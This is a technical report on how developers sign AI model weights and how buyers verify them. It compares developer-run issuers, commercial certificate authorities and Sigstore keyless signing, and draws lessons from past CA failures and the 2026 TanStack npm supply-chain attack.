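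The most thorough defence is a public transparency log. The Lab records every key in it, and buyers' software rejects any key that comes without proof that it was logged. The Lab then can't use key B on even one buyer without publishing it in the log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes logging signatures too, so that a rogue insider can't quietly release a model in the company's name.

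A log makes such an attack visible but doesn't prevent it. Somebody has to read the log and know which keys belong there, and for most keys only the Lab knows. This works well against intruders and insiders, because the Lab's security team will want to catch them. But if the Lab as a whole is cheating, an outsider who sees key B in the log may have no way to tell that anything is wrong. The log's operator could also show different versions to different people, so readers have to compare copies.

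### The case for and against

The best argument for a developer-run issuer is that the developer already knows the facts a certificate depends on. Example Lab knows which machine publishes its releases, which employees may use it and who left last week. An outside issuer has to learn all this from the Lab, so its certificates can hardly be more accurate than what the Lab tells it.

Another argument is that the buyer doesn't have to trust anyone new. A buyer who runs the Lab's model already trusts the Lab not to have planted a backdoor in it, and would still have to if an outside issuer provided the keys.

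Issuing its own keys also lets a developer replace them quickly. A provider with 500 deployments that follows Sharif's advice to replace inference keys at least monthly needs at least 6,000 new keys a year, which it can make itself in seconds. An outside issuer could keep up only if it automated its checks, and the provider would then depend on that issuer being online. A developer-run issuer can work on a closed network, and it keeps working when an outside company has an outage or goes out of business.

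The main argument against this arrangement is that nobody checks what the developer says about its own keys. If a former employee takes a copy of the root key, or a manager orders a backdated signature, no outsider can refuse.

Outsiders also can't see the developer's rules for issuing and using keys, whereas public certificate authorities have to follow published rules. In its two guides to model signing, NVIDIA doesn't state who can use the signing key, how many people must approve a signature or what would lead it to withdraw the certificate. It may well have strict rules, and it refers readers to a white paper for its wider security measures. But a buyer who has only the guides has to trust that the rules are strict, and an auditor has nothing to compare NVIDIA's conduct with. A developer could remedy much of this by publishing its rules and having someone check that it follows them.

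The arrangement seems to suit a large developer whose customers can get the root certificate in person or with a contract. It works less well for strangers, who may have to get the certificate from a website.

Issuing and holding their own keys is also hard for small developers. Someone who fine-tunes models at home and uploads them to Hugging Face may have no website on which to publish a public key. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes that a third-party host publish the key files for people who run web agents and have the same problem. Before listing a key, the host sends the developer a random value to sign, which proves that the developer has the private key. The host never holds the private key, so someone who breaks into the host can publish false keys or remove real ones, but can't sign with the keys that developers already have.

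Singh also recommends giving each developer a separate web address. Otherwise, software that identifies developers by address will treat all of the host's customers as one, and may block them all when one misbehaves. The host should also keep a public log of every change, for the reasons above. Model hubs could do the same for the people who upload to them, but small developers would then depend on an outside party again.

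### How well developers look after their keys

A developer-run issuer is only as reliable as the developer's habits, which two large studies suggest are often poor. Both studies measured signatures by ordinary developers, mostly on software, so their findings apply more to individuals than to a company with a dedicated release team.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared signatures on four sites in 2023.

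| Site | What developers sign | Signing policy or tools | Share signed | Share of signatures valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Played down from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to a model's files | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

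On Hugging Face, developers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits (recorded changes), and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Nobody outside the company can tell what went wrong with the rest, because Hugging Face collects its users' public keys but doesn't publish them, and it refused Schorlemmer and colleagues' request for access. Anyone checking a signature had to trust Hugging Face's label of "verified" or "unverified". Even a valid signature covered only one commit, and a model could contain both signed and unsigned commits.

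These figures are old and predate the OMS format, but the comparison between the sites is still useful. Nearly everyone signs where signing is compulsory, and signatures are reliable where a tool makes them, because Docker's tool blocks uploads of bad signatures. On Maven Central and PyPI, where developers managed their own keys, more than 99% of the failures in 2023 involved public keys, for example because a key had expired or could not be found. Some developers had even signed with keys that had already expired. Well-known attacks, such as the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, did not noticeably change how often people signed.

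In *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*, Shittu, Sadik and colleagues (2026) followed 71,694 developers across 16.1 million commits. They found that 89% of the developers had at least one signed commit, but 82.69% of the signed commits came from GitHub's website, where GitHub signs automatically with its own key. Among developers with signed commits, 94.29% had signed only through the website. Such a signature shows that someone was logged in to the account, so a thief with the password would get the same "verified" label.

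Of the 61,364 developers who also made commits outside GitHub's website, 5.94% had signed at least one with their own key. About one in eight of the signatures made outside the website failed GitHub's check, mostly because nobody had registered the key with GitHub.

A large minority of those who started signing did not keep it up. Shittu and colleagues report that 42.33% lapsed, meaning that they made unsigned commits after their last signed one. This probably overstates how many stopped for good, because it includes anyone who signs on and off and didn't sign their latest commit. The figure also seems inconsistent with the study's breakdown by account age, in which no group has a lapse rate above 30.5%. The overall rate can't be 42% unless the definitions differ.

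Schorlemmer and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that people who start signing tend to continue. Outside Maven Central, a package with one signed release was about forty times as likely as an average package to have its next release signed. The two findings are compatible because they measure different things, and forty times a rate of 0.1% is only 4%.

Shittu and colleagues also looked at the keys that 122,050 users had registered with GitHub. They found that 28.39% of these users had at least one "dead key", meaning a key more than two years old with no expiry date, and that 99.81% of the expired keys had never been revoked. Both figures make the problem sound worse than it is. A key can count as dead even if its owner uses it every day, most of the keys are of a type that can't have an expiry date, and many are for logging in rather than signing. Only 3,096 keys had expired, and software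 can reject an expired key without a revocation. More worryingly, keys pile up over time because nobody has the job of removing them. Of the users with accounts over ten years old, 53.46% had a dead key, compared with 4.37% of those who had joined within the past year.

A developer that wants to run its own issuer should have its release system, rather than individuals, sign every model. The system should do this automatically and block the release of any model without a valid signature, and a named team should own the keys.

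### How many models carry a signature today

There seems to be no current count of signed models, even for Hugging Face, which had 1,699,968 models in October 2025, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

The available information comes from the companies that sign, including NVIDIA, Red Hat and IBM. IBM signs its Granite language models and still calls the feature experimental. In October 2025, it told the press that Granite 4.0 models were the first in the world to be both cryptographically signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). That can only be true of the combination, since NVIDIA had already been signing models for half a year.

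IBM's instructions for these models have also always relied on more than the company's own assurance. IBM signed versions up to 4.2 with a login identity, then switched to certificates that trace back to DigiCert for version 5.0.

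## When a certificate authority vouches for the signer

Since IBM switched to DigiCert, a certificate authority (CA), buyers no longer have to rely on IBM alone to tell them which key is IBM's. CAs have vouched for software publishers since the 1990s, and most of the rules for getting a certificate to sign models were written for software.

The main rulebook is the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026). The Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and companies whose software relies on certificates. Its rules define code as "a contiguous set of bits" that someone has signed or can sign, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. The rules cover only CAs whose root certificates come with widely used software, such as an operating system, so they don't apply to a company that runs an issuer purely for internal use.

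### How Example Lab would get a certificate

Example Lab would go through six steps:

1. The Lab generates a key pair inside a hardware security module (HSM). Since June 2023 the module has had to meet at least level 2 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard with four levels, or an equivalent grade under the international Common Criteria. The Lab can own the module, rent one from a cloud company or leave the key with a signing service, which must meet level 3.
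2. An authorised employee sends the CA the public key, the company's details and a request for a certificate.
3. The CA checks the Lab's legal name and address. It can use a government register, a reliable database, a site visit or a letter from someone like a lawyer or accountant. It then confirms the request through a phone number or address that it verified independently of the person asking.
4. The Lab proves that the private key is in suitable hardware.
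5. The CA signs a certificate that links the public key to the legal name. Since 1 March 2026 the certificate can last at most 460 days, down from 39 months.
6. The CA runs a revocation service around the clock. It must revoke the certificate within 24 hours if it gets evidence that someone has stolen the key, or reasonable assurance that someone has signed malware with it. For lesser problems, such as wrong information in the certificate, it has up to five days.

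If the Lab is less than three years old, as many AI companies are, the CA must also check the identity of the employee who made the request. For an "extended validation" (EV) certificate, the CA confirms that the company has a real place of business and is operating. No CA employee can both check and approve an EV application.

The finished certificate would contain something like this:

```
Name:        Example Lab, Inc.
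Location:    California, US
Public key:  (the Lab's key)
Valid:       1 October 2026 to 3 January 2028
Policy:      2.23.140.1.4.1
Revocation:  (web address of the CA's list)
```

A relying party can use the policy number to see which rules apply. Since 15 September 2026, every new code-signing certificate under the Forum's rules has had to include either this number or 2.23.140.1.3, which marks an EV certificate. CAs also sell certificates from private roots, which these rules don't cover, so an auditor should look for the policy number and not rely on a well-known CA's name.

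A CA may issue a standard certificate based on an identity check that is up to 825 days old. If the certificate lasts 460 days, the check can be 1,285 days old, or about three and a half years, when the certificate expires. For EV certificates, a CA may reuse most information for up to 398 days.

Buyers may also learn of a revocation late. The CA only has to update its list of revoked certificates once a week, and each list can stay valid for ten days. A buyer's software that relies on a stored copy could therefore accept a stolen key for some days after the CA has revoked the key's certificate.

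### Proving that the key is in hardware

The Forum allows seven methods of proof in the fourth step, and they differ a lot in strength. The most direct is key attestation, in which the HSM signs a statement about the Lab's key, for instance that the HSM generated it and will not export it. The HSM signs with a separate attestation key supplied by its manufacturer. The CA checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer, so it is trusting the manufacturer to have built the HSM properly.

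Manufacturers use different formats for these statements, so a CA needs separate software for each. *PKIX Evidence for Remote Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025), a draft for an IETF working group, proposes a common format that would let a CA see which module holds the key, whether the module is running in its certified mode and whether anyone can extract the key.

Some cloud services don't offer key attestation. According to a list kept by the PKI Consortium, customers can get it from Google's Cloud HSM and Microsoft's Azure Managed HSM, but not from Azure Key Vault, AWS KMS or AWS CloudHSM. The hardware isn't always the obstacle, since AWS CloudHSM is listed as running on equipment from Marvell, as are Google's Cloud HSM and Azure Managed HSM.

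A lab that keeps its key with Amazon can use another of the seven methods, such as a report on how it has configured the cloud service. The CA can also send the Lab a module with the key already inside, or rely on an approved auditor who watched the Lab create the key. It may even accept an internal IT audit, in which the Lab's own staff confirm that they use only suitable hardware, though this is little better than taking the Lab's word. The rules don't require the certificate to record which method the CA used, so a buyer can't tell whether the CA relied on a statement signed by a chip or one written by an employee. An auditor can ask the Lab for the evidence it gave the CA.

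All seven methods concern where the key is kept, not who can use it, so an intruder with an authorised user's login can still get altered weights signed.

### What the certificate adds

A buyer mainly gains a legal name that someone outside the company has checked. An intruder at a hosting site can still make a new key pair and claim it belongs to Example Lab, but a careful CA will not issue a certificate for it in the Lab's name.

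Under the Forum's rules, a certificate identifies only the publisher, who need not own the copyright. It doesn't show that Example Lab trained the model, or that it did so as it claims. The CA never receives the weights and takes no part in signing them.

Legal names can mislead too, because two companies in different places can have the same one. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an EV website certificate in that name. The payment company Stripe is a different business, registered in Delaware. An EV code-signing certificate normally includes the company's registration number and place of registration, so a buyer who knows the right values can tell the two apart. A standard certificate need not include those details.

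A more immediate problem for buyers is that the OMS verification tool, when checking a signature made with a certificate, takes a root certificate to trust but not the name of the expected signer. This works well with NVIDIA's private root, since only NVIDIA can issue certificates under it. But if the buyer gives the tool a public CA's root, a signature from any of that CA's customers could pass. The buyer also has to check whose certificate was used, which is presumably why IBM publishes its certificates' fingerprints.

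If a CA makes a mistake, the buyer may get no compensation. For standard certificates, the Forum lets a CA disclaim any liability to people who relied on the certificate, except what the CA's own policy promises.

### Who supervises the CAs

An independent auditor must audit each CA's compliance with the rules at least once a year, and the CA must publish the report within three months of the end of the audit period. Between audits, the CA re-examines a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued. When a CA creates a new root key, an auditor must watch or the CA must film the whole procedure.

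Browser and operating system makers, unlike the auditors and the Forum, can put a CA out of business because they decide which root certificates their software accepts. For website certificates, these companies include Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft. The group is much smaller for code signing, as the vote on the 460-day limit shows. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), Microsoft's staff proposed the change, seven CAs voted for it, two abstained, and Microsoft was the only software maker to vote. A ballot needs the support of at least one software maker, so this one could not have passed without Microsoft. In its notice, the Forum gave the quorum as 11 and reported that the vote met it, although ten members took part.

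Model signing has even less of this supervision. When a browser maker rejects a CA, the next update protects all its users. With OMS, each buyer chooses the root, so if a CA proves careless, each buyer has to hear about it and remove the root from their own checks. A company that makes widely used software for running models could take on the browser makers' role by shipping and maintaining a list of accepted roots.

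### Three CAs that lost the browsers' trust

The usual argument for a certificate authority (CA) is that an independent company has no reason to lie for the developer and can refuse an improper request. Three well-known failures show how far this independence protects the relying party. They involved website certificates, but issuing those is similar to issuing certificates to AI developers.

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its network and, on 10 July, began issuing false certificates. The security firm Fox-IT investigated for the Dutch interior ministry and published its findings in *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). The intruder had taken over every server that managed DigiNotar's CAs, and Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not be sure it had found them all,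 according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*. Someone used one of the certificates, for google.com, to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran, affecting 298,140 internet addresses, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*.

DigiNotar discovered some of the false certificates itself but kept quiet. It admitted the breach only after the attacks on Google's users had come to light, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, listed this delay first among the problems. The attacks came to light because Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys to expect for Google's own sites, warned a user in Iran. Browser makers then rejected DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government took control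 of the company, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. Choosing a better CA would not have protected its users, because browsers accepted a certificate for google.com from any CA they trusted.

Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, let partner companies issue certificates under its roots without checking their work closely enough. In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found suspicious certificates in public logs and reported them to a Mozilla discussion group. Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold the business to DigiCert that year. Browsers completed most of the change in 2018, the year given in DigiCert's *The Entrust Distrust*, an advertisement for a webinar on the next such case.

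Entrust lost Chrome's trust without any known break-in. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traced Entrust's disputes with Mozilla and other software makers back to 2020. Hours after Ristić published it, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. In a statement quoted in *Chrome’s Entrust Certificate Distrust*, Google's security team cited "a pattern of compliance failures" over six years and promises of improvement that Entrust had not kept. Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications" (Red Sift, *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*). That may be true of the individual errors, but Google objected that a CA that doesn't fix small errors can't be trusted to handle a serious one.

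Chrome began blocking new Entrust certificates on 12 November 2024, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Existing certificates kept working until they expired, which gave Entrust's customers time to find another CA. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor, in early 2025.

None of the three companies survived as a public website CA, so losing the browsers' trust is a severe penalty. A developer that runs its own issuer faces no similar penalty. If NVIDIA handled its root key badly, customers could complain, but they would probably still want its models.

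However, the penalty came late in every case, and independence alone did not expose the problem. Browser makers already required audits of the CAs in their programmes, yet the warnings came from a browser's built-in list, a researcher reading public logs, and incident reports that browser makers also require CAs to publish. Most of these safeguards don't exist for signed models. A CA for model signing would therefore be less safe than a CA for websites, even if the same company and staff ran both.

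### One careless CA among fifty

DigiNotar's case shows that a system which accepts many CAs is only as strong as the weakest. Suppose a buyer's software accepts 50 CAs, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of issuing a wrongful certificate. This figure is only an illustration. If the CAs fail independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

```
1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%
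```

Over ten years it rises to about 39%. With a single accepted CA the figures are 0.1% and 1.0%.

Most wrongful certificates would not involve Example Lab, so 4.9% overstates the yearly danger to the Lab's users from random mistakes. It may understate the danger from deliberate attacks, because an attacker who wants a certificate in the Lab's name will look for the most careless of the 50 CAs. The Lab is exposed to that CA even if it buys its own certificates from the best one on the market.

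A buyer can avoid most of this by accepting only certificates that come from the developer's CA and carry the developer's exact legal name. The buyer has to learn both the CA and the name from the developer, ideally in a contract, because a web page announcing the right CA has the same weakness as one announcing the right key. If IBM's users compare all three fingerprints with IBM's page, for example, they rely mainly on that page, and DigiCert's identity check adds little. DigiCert still provides a revocation service, and its root certificate is easy to find from other sources.

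### Public logs of certificates

The standard response to the weakest-link problem is to make every certificate public. Under Certificate Transparency, a CA sends each new website certificate to public append-only logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to including the certificate. Chrome has required these timestamps on all new certificates since 2018. Google, for example, can watch the logs for google.com certificates it didn't request.

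Logs also help when software makers punish a CA. In the Entrust case, Google used the timestamps from the logs to separate old certificates from new ones. If Chrome had relied on the issue date in each certificate, Entrust could have evaded the ban by backdating new ones.

This protection doesn't extend to code signing. The Forum's rules don't require a CA to publish its code-signing certificates or notify others of them; the relevant sections read only "No stipulation". If a CA gave a stranger a code-signing certificate in Example Lab's name, the Lab would probably learn of it only when someone noticed a false signature. Developers who sign models with a CA's certificate face the same problem, since they would normally use the same kind of certificate or a private one.

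The Forum could close the gap by requiring CAs to log code-signing certificates. Developers of model-signing tools could also act without the Forum, by making their tools reject any certificate without proof of logging. Sigstore already requires this proof for its own certificates.

### Who recommends or offers CAs for AI

The clearest official recommendation comes from *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to sign the original version of a dataset and to have each person who changes the data sign the revision. It also encourages them to "use trusted certificate authorities to verify this process".

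That sentence is the only support for CAs in the guidance's list of best practices, and it is fairly weak. It covers data, not weights, and doesn't specify whether the CA should be public or run by the organisation itself. An internal CA seems more practical for signatures by individual employees, since the employer knows who works there.

The guidance also calls for quantum-resistant signatures, which conflicts with using a public CA. The Forum's code-signing rules list only RSA, ECDSA and DSA keys, and a CA must also sign its certificates with one of these. A large enough quantum computer could break all three. A developer that wants to follow both parts of the advice would need a private issuer for now. The lack of a quantum-resistant option matters more since Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they found weaknesses in cryptography now in use.

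The agencies separately recommend that buyers require a "formal certification" from dataset and model providers that their systems are free from known compromised data. A CA's certificate doesn't provide this promise about content.

There seems to be no public CA programme for model weights, with its own rules, audits and list of accepted roots. Judging by their titles, none of the ballots listed in the CA/Browser Forum's *Code Signing Certificate Working Group Ballots* is about AI models. Individual CAs do sell model signing. DigiCert's *Trust Without Compromise in AI*, a sales paper from 2025, describes a customer's software automatically signing models through DigiCert's service, but it calls its customer scenarios hypothetical and says the company is still adapting its software-signing products for models. IBM's Granite certificates are better evidence that a CA will vouch for a company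 that signs models.

The nearest working scheme for a whole sector is in digital media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers and software companies, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of the origin and edits of an image or video. C2PA keeps a trust list of CAs that may issue certificates to products that have passed its conformance programme. Software that checks a credential can then show whether the signer's certificate traces back to a CA on the list. Such a certificate covers more than the signer's legal name, because the product that makes the signatures has also passed an assessment.

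Developers can use the same format for models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to attach a credential to a dataset or a set of weights and name the "ingredients" that went into it. For a fine-tuned model, these are the base model and the fine-tuning data, so the format can record the link that Sharif's draft lacks. A trust list for weights would require an assessor to examine how each developer trains and releases its models, which is much harder than testing a camera.

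Secure signing can be hard to get right even in cameras. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6 III could be made to sign a picture from another camera by including that picture in a multiple-exposure shot. This did not require stealing a key or impersonating Nikon. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked all the certificates it had issued for the service. The revocation also affected photographers whose signed pictures were genuine.

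## When a login identity replaces the long-lived key

A code-signing certificate from a CA can last 460 days, and Example Lab has to guard the matching key throughout. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, shortens that period to minutes. The Lab makes a new key for each signature, proves who it is by logging in, and throws the key away afterwards. Engineers call this "keyless" signing, although each signature still uses a key.

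Sigstore recommends this as the default for every machine-learning pipeline, and the OMS tool uses it unless the signer chooses another method.

### Signing and checking a model

Suppose Example Lab's release manager signs the three-file model. The steps below follow Sigstore's *Security model* and Sigstore's *Threat Model*:

1. The signing software creates a key pair in the computer's memory. It never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore.
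2. The release manager logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns a token, a short signed message stating who has logged in. An automated release job can get a token of its own, with no person involved.
3. The software sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, enters the certificate in a public log and issues it. The certificate links the key to the login identity, names the provider and expires within minutes.
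4. The software signs the manifest, the list of files and hashes.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log for signatures, and gets back proof that Rekor has recorded them.
6. The software discards the private key. The signature, certificate and proof go into the envelope that accompanies the model.

The release manager sees almost none of this. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), signing a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 takes one command and a login. Red Hat then deletes the model's settings file, and the next signature check fails.

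The buyer's command looks like this:

```
model_signing verify sigstore --signature model.sig \
  --identity release@lab.example \
  --identity_provider https://github.com/login/oauth \
  example-model
```

The buyer has to specify both the identity and the login provider when checking a signature. Fulcio issues certificates to anyone who can log in, so a check that accepted any identity would also accept a stranger's signature. The provider matters because a careless one might let someone else open an account under the Lab's email address.

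The buyer still has to learn the right identity from the Lab, but an email address is easier to handle than a key's fingerprint and stays the same even though the key changes with every signature.

The certificate has expired by the time anyone downloads the model, so the buyer's software checks a signed timestamp to confirm that the Lab signed while the certificate was valid. Rekor originally supplied this timestamp, so an intruder who controlled Rekor could make a signature from outside that period look valid. Rekor version 2, which Sigstore released in October 2025, uses a timestamp from a separate service instead, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*. Sigstore runs one such service, and signers who want more independence can choose another.

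A thief has very little time to use a short-lived key, and Sigstore doesn't need to revoke its certificates because they expire within minutes. However, the signature on a bad model remains valid indefinitely. If the Lab finds a backdoor in a model it has signed, it has to tell buyers to block that model, and each buyer needs a way to receive and apply these notices.

### Who the buyer has to trust

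With Sigstore, the Lab no longer has a long-lived key to guard, but the buyer has to rely on more parties. The first five rows of this table draw on Sigstore's analysis, and the last row draws on the TanStack attack described below.

| Party | What an intruder there could do | What limits or reveals the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Sign as any of its users | The public logs, if users watch them |
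| Signer's account | Sign as that user | Two-factor login, and the public logs |
| Operator of Fulcio | Get a certificate in anyone's name | The public logs; the root keyholders can withdraw trust in Fulcio |
| Operator of Rekor | Deny that a valid signature exists or, in version 1, falsify its time | People who compare copies of the log |
| Root keyholders | Replace the keys of every Sigstore service | At least three of the five must sign |
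| Build system that logs in | Sign altered files as the developer | Isolation between jobs |

The trust anchor is a set of five root keys, each held by a different person. The buyer's software accepts new keys for Fulcio and Rekor only if at least three of the holders have signed the change. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* names the first five holders, who created their keys at a public ceremony in June 2021: Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway of Red Hat, Dan Lorenc of Google, Marina Moore of New York University and Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University. Joshua Lock took over from Hinds in July 2022, according to an older list in Sigstore's *root-signing*. The holders may have changed since.

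The keyholders keep their keys on small hardware tokens. According to Sigstore's keyholder manual, they sign updates two or three times a year, each on their own computer, and submit their signatures through GitHub. An attacker would have to corrupt three keyholders, and any three in the original group worked for at least two different employers. If someone steals Fulcio's key, the keyholders can withdraw it and record the time of the theft so that earlier signatures remain valid, but Sigstore has no way to recover from the theft of three root keys.

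The identity provider is harder to assess. Anyone who gets into the release manager's account can sign as the Lab, so Sigstore recommends two-factor login. But Sigstore can't enforce this, because the login protocol, OpenID Connect, doesn't let it check whether an account uses a second factor, and a buyer can't check either.

A Fulcio certificate also gives less assurance than one from a commercial CA. It shows that someone could log in to an account, but nobody has looked up the company in a register or phoned its office. However, it is free and available to people without a company, such as hobbyists who fine-tune models at home.

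OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google and Kaggle prototype that would make signing even easier for such people. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, acts as the identity provider. Authors upload a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it in their name. But one company then stores the model, confirms the author's identity and makes the signature. An intruder there could replace a model and sign the replacement as its author, much as a thief with a GitHub password gets GitHub's automatic signature. The author could find the false signature in the public log, but would have to look for it.

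### Valid attestations on malicious packages

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They released 84 versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware then spread to other publishers' packages, including some from Mistral AI.

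All 84 carried valid attestations signed through Sigstore. The most useful analysis comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a project that grades how well build systems protect what they produce. The attackers got their own code into TanStack's real release job, took the token that the job uses to log in, and used it to get a genuine certificate. They didn't forge a signature or break into Sigstore. The attestations named the correct repository, release script and build service, so the check would have succeeded even for a buyer who specified exactly the right identity and provider.

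Three safeguards failed:

- An automated job ran an outsider's code with the project's own privileges.
- That code was able to alter stored files that the release job later reused.
- Code running inside the release job could reach the job's login token.

The short life of Sigstore's certificates didn't help, because the attackers needed them only for moments.

According to SLSA, npm's built-in system reaches only SLSA's Build Level 2, although several reports described the packages as having Level 3 attestations. At Level 2, the developer builds on a hosted service, which signs a record of what it built and from which source. Someone who uploads a fake package therefore can't get a record that points to the real project's repository. But Level 2 doesn't require the service to isolate builds from one another.

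Level 3 requires that one build cannot alter files another build will use, and that build steps cannot reach the signing key or the platform's other secrets. SLSA says a platform that met these requirements would have prevented the TanStack attack. That is nearly true by definition, since Level 3 forbids what went wrong. In practice, it is hard to find out which level a platform meets, and the mistaken reports suggest that a valid attestation can easily mislead people about this.

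Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also shifts the buyer's trust from every developer who can influence the release job to the platform. On GitHub, a project reaches Level 3 by replacing its own release script with a shared one, so the buyer depends on whoever controls the shared script. Fewer people can do damage, but in SLSA's words, the trust root "moves rather than disappears". Even a perfectly isolated platform will build malicious source code if someone gets it into the repository.

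Sigstore has suggested that training software could sign a model automatically whenever the training code saves it. This is convenient, but a training job typically loads many outside libraries, and if the job holds its own login token, malicious code in any of them might be able to use that token. It is safer to pass the finished files to a separate signing job that runs none of the training code. The signing job would still sign altered weights if it received them, but malicious code in the training job couldn't take the token and sign other files in the Lab's name.

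SLSA also recommends rebuilders, independent parties who rebuild a package from source on their own machines. A poisoned build would then differ from the clean one, at least for software that builds identically each time. Liu and Tsai propose the same for quantised copies of models. Rebuilding is much less practical for original weights, because few outsiders could afford to repeat a large training run. Model developers therefore have more reason to isolate their signing jobs.

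### Watching for signatures that nobody planned

A simple alert for packages published by a failed release run might have limited the damage at TanStack. Both runs that published the malicious packages ended with the status "failed" because a test had found a problem, but the packages were already out by then. Tools that verify attestations don't normally check this status. SLSA estimates that such an alert would have detected the attack within minutes.

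Rekor offers another way to notice an attack. As with a log of keys, buyers' software can reject anything without proof of logging, so an attacker who signs a false model has to leave a public record.

Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records a signature made with a stolen login like any other. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that the log's security benefits shrink greatly if nobody monitors new entries. Sigstore relies on the owner of each identity to do that monitoring.

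Until recently this was very hard to do. NVIDIA wanted to watch for misuse of the login identity that signs releases of its AICR software. As NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains, the first version of Rekor had no search by the identity in a certificate, so NVIDIA had to read every entry from every user. The scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew:

```
24 hours of scanning / 50 = about 29 minutes of new entries
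```

Rekor v2 lets software read entries in batches of 256, which NVIDIA found to be about a hundred times faster. By these rough figures, a scan now runs about twice as fast as the log grows. Each year's entries also go into a new log, so a monitor never has to search billions of old ones.

The tools have improved too. In December 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits reported that it was getting rekor-monitor ready for production. This program alerts developers when a new signature appears under their identity, and anyone with a GitHub repository can run it. In a report on the first quarter of 2026, Sigstore (2026) said that work was under way on a website for monitoring the log, and that the public service would switch to Rekor v2 by default "in the coming months".

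Sigstore has also added support for witnesses, independent parties that confirm each new state of the log. They make it harder for an operator to show one buyer a different log from the one everyone else sees. Sigstore's *Releases* lists this feature in a November 2025 version of the Rekor v2 software.

At TanStack, a good monitor would have reported dozens of new signatures, all under the project's real identity, but someone would still have had to know that no release was due. Spotting an unplanned release should be easier for a model developer that publishes a few models a month. The Lab could automatically compare each new log entry with its release schedule and treat any extra signature as an emergency. It would also need a quick way to warn users, because some might already have downloaded the false model before the alarm went off.

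### Public and private instances

A public log reveals things a company may want to keep private. Each signature in Rekor comes with the signer's identity, which can be a personal email address, and a hash of the signed artefact. Nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash, but a lab that signed every internal version would show competitors how often it produces new versions.

A company can therefore run its own Fulcio, Rekor and root keys. Sigstore's *Bring-your-own sTUF with TUF* lists privacy and legal requirements to control the whole system among the reasons to do so. The company also avoids depending on the public service's capacity and uptime.

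The drawback is that Example Lab becomes a developer-run issuer again. Its keys are still short-lived, which protects against theft, but the same company now runs the login system, the CA and the log. Outsiders can't search a private log for suspicious signatures, and a dishonest executive could have a false entry added or an inconvenient one removed. The Lab could reduce these risks by letting an independent party keep a copy of the log.

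A private instance also brings back the problem of getting the trust anchor to everyone who needs it. Petrov (2026), who set one up, found that every machine checking signatures needed a file with the instance's trusted keys, and every machine making signatures needed a second file with the addresses of its services. Copying these files by hand is tedious, and the copies go out of date when the keys or addresses change. Petrov turned to The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its own keys. But software that has never contacted the Lab still needs a first root file from a trusted source.

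According to NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, a user of AICR can add a private root when checking a signed bundle, but the software still accepts the public root. A successful check therefore doesn't prove that the bundle came from the private system, so the user also has to specify the expected signer.

Verification doesn't always require a connection to either kind of instance. The signature comes with proof that it was logged, so NVIDIA's software can check it offline once it has stored the trusted keys. But Sigstore changes some of its keys a few times a year, and a closed network has to import the new ones or checks will start to fail.

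Sigstore suggests that a company log its internal work privately and make public entries only for what it releases. This compromise seems right for most AI developers. Buyers gain little from a log that only the seller can read, and the public entry for a released model reveals little that the release doesn't.

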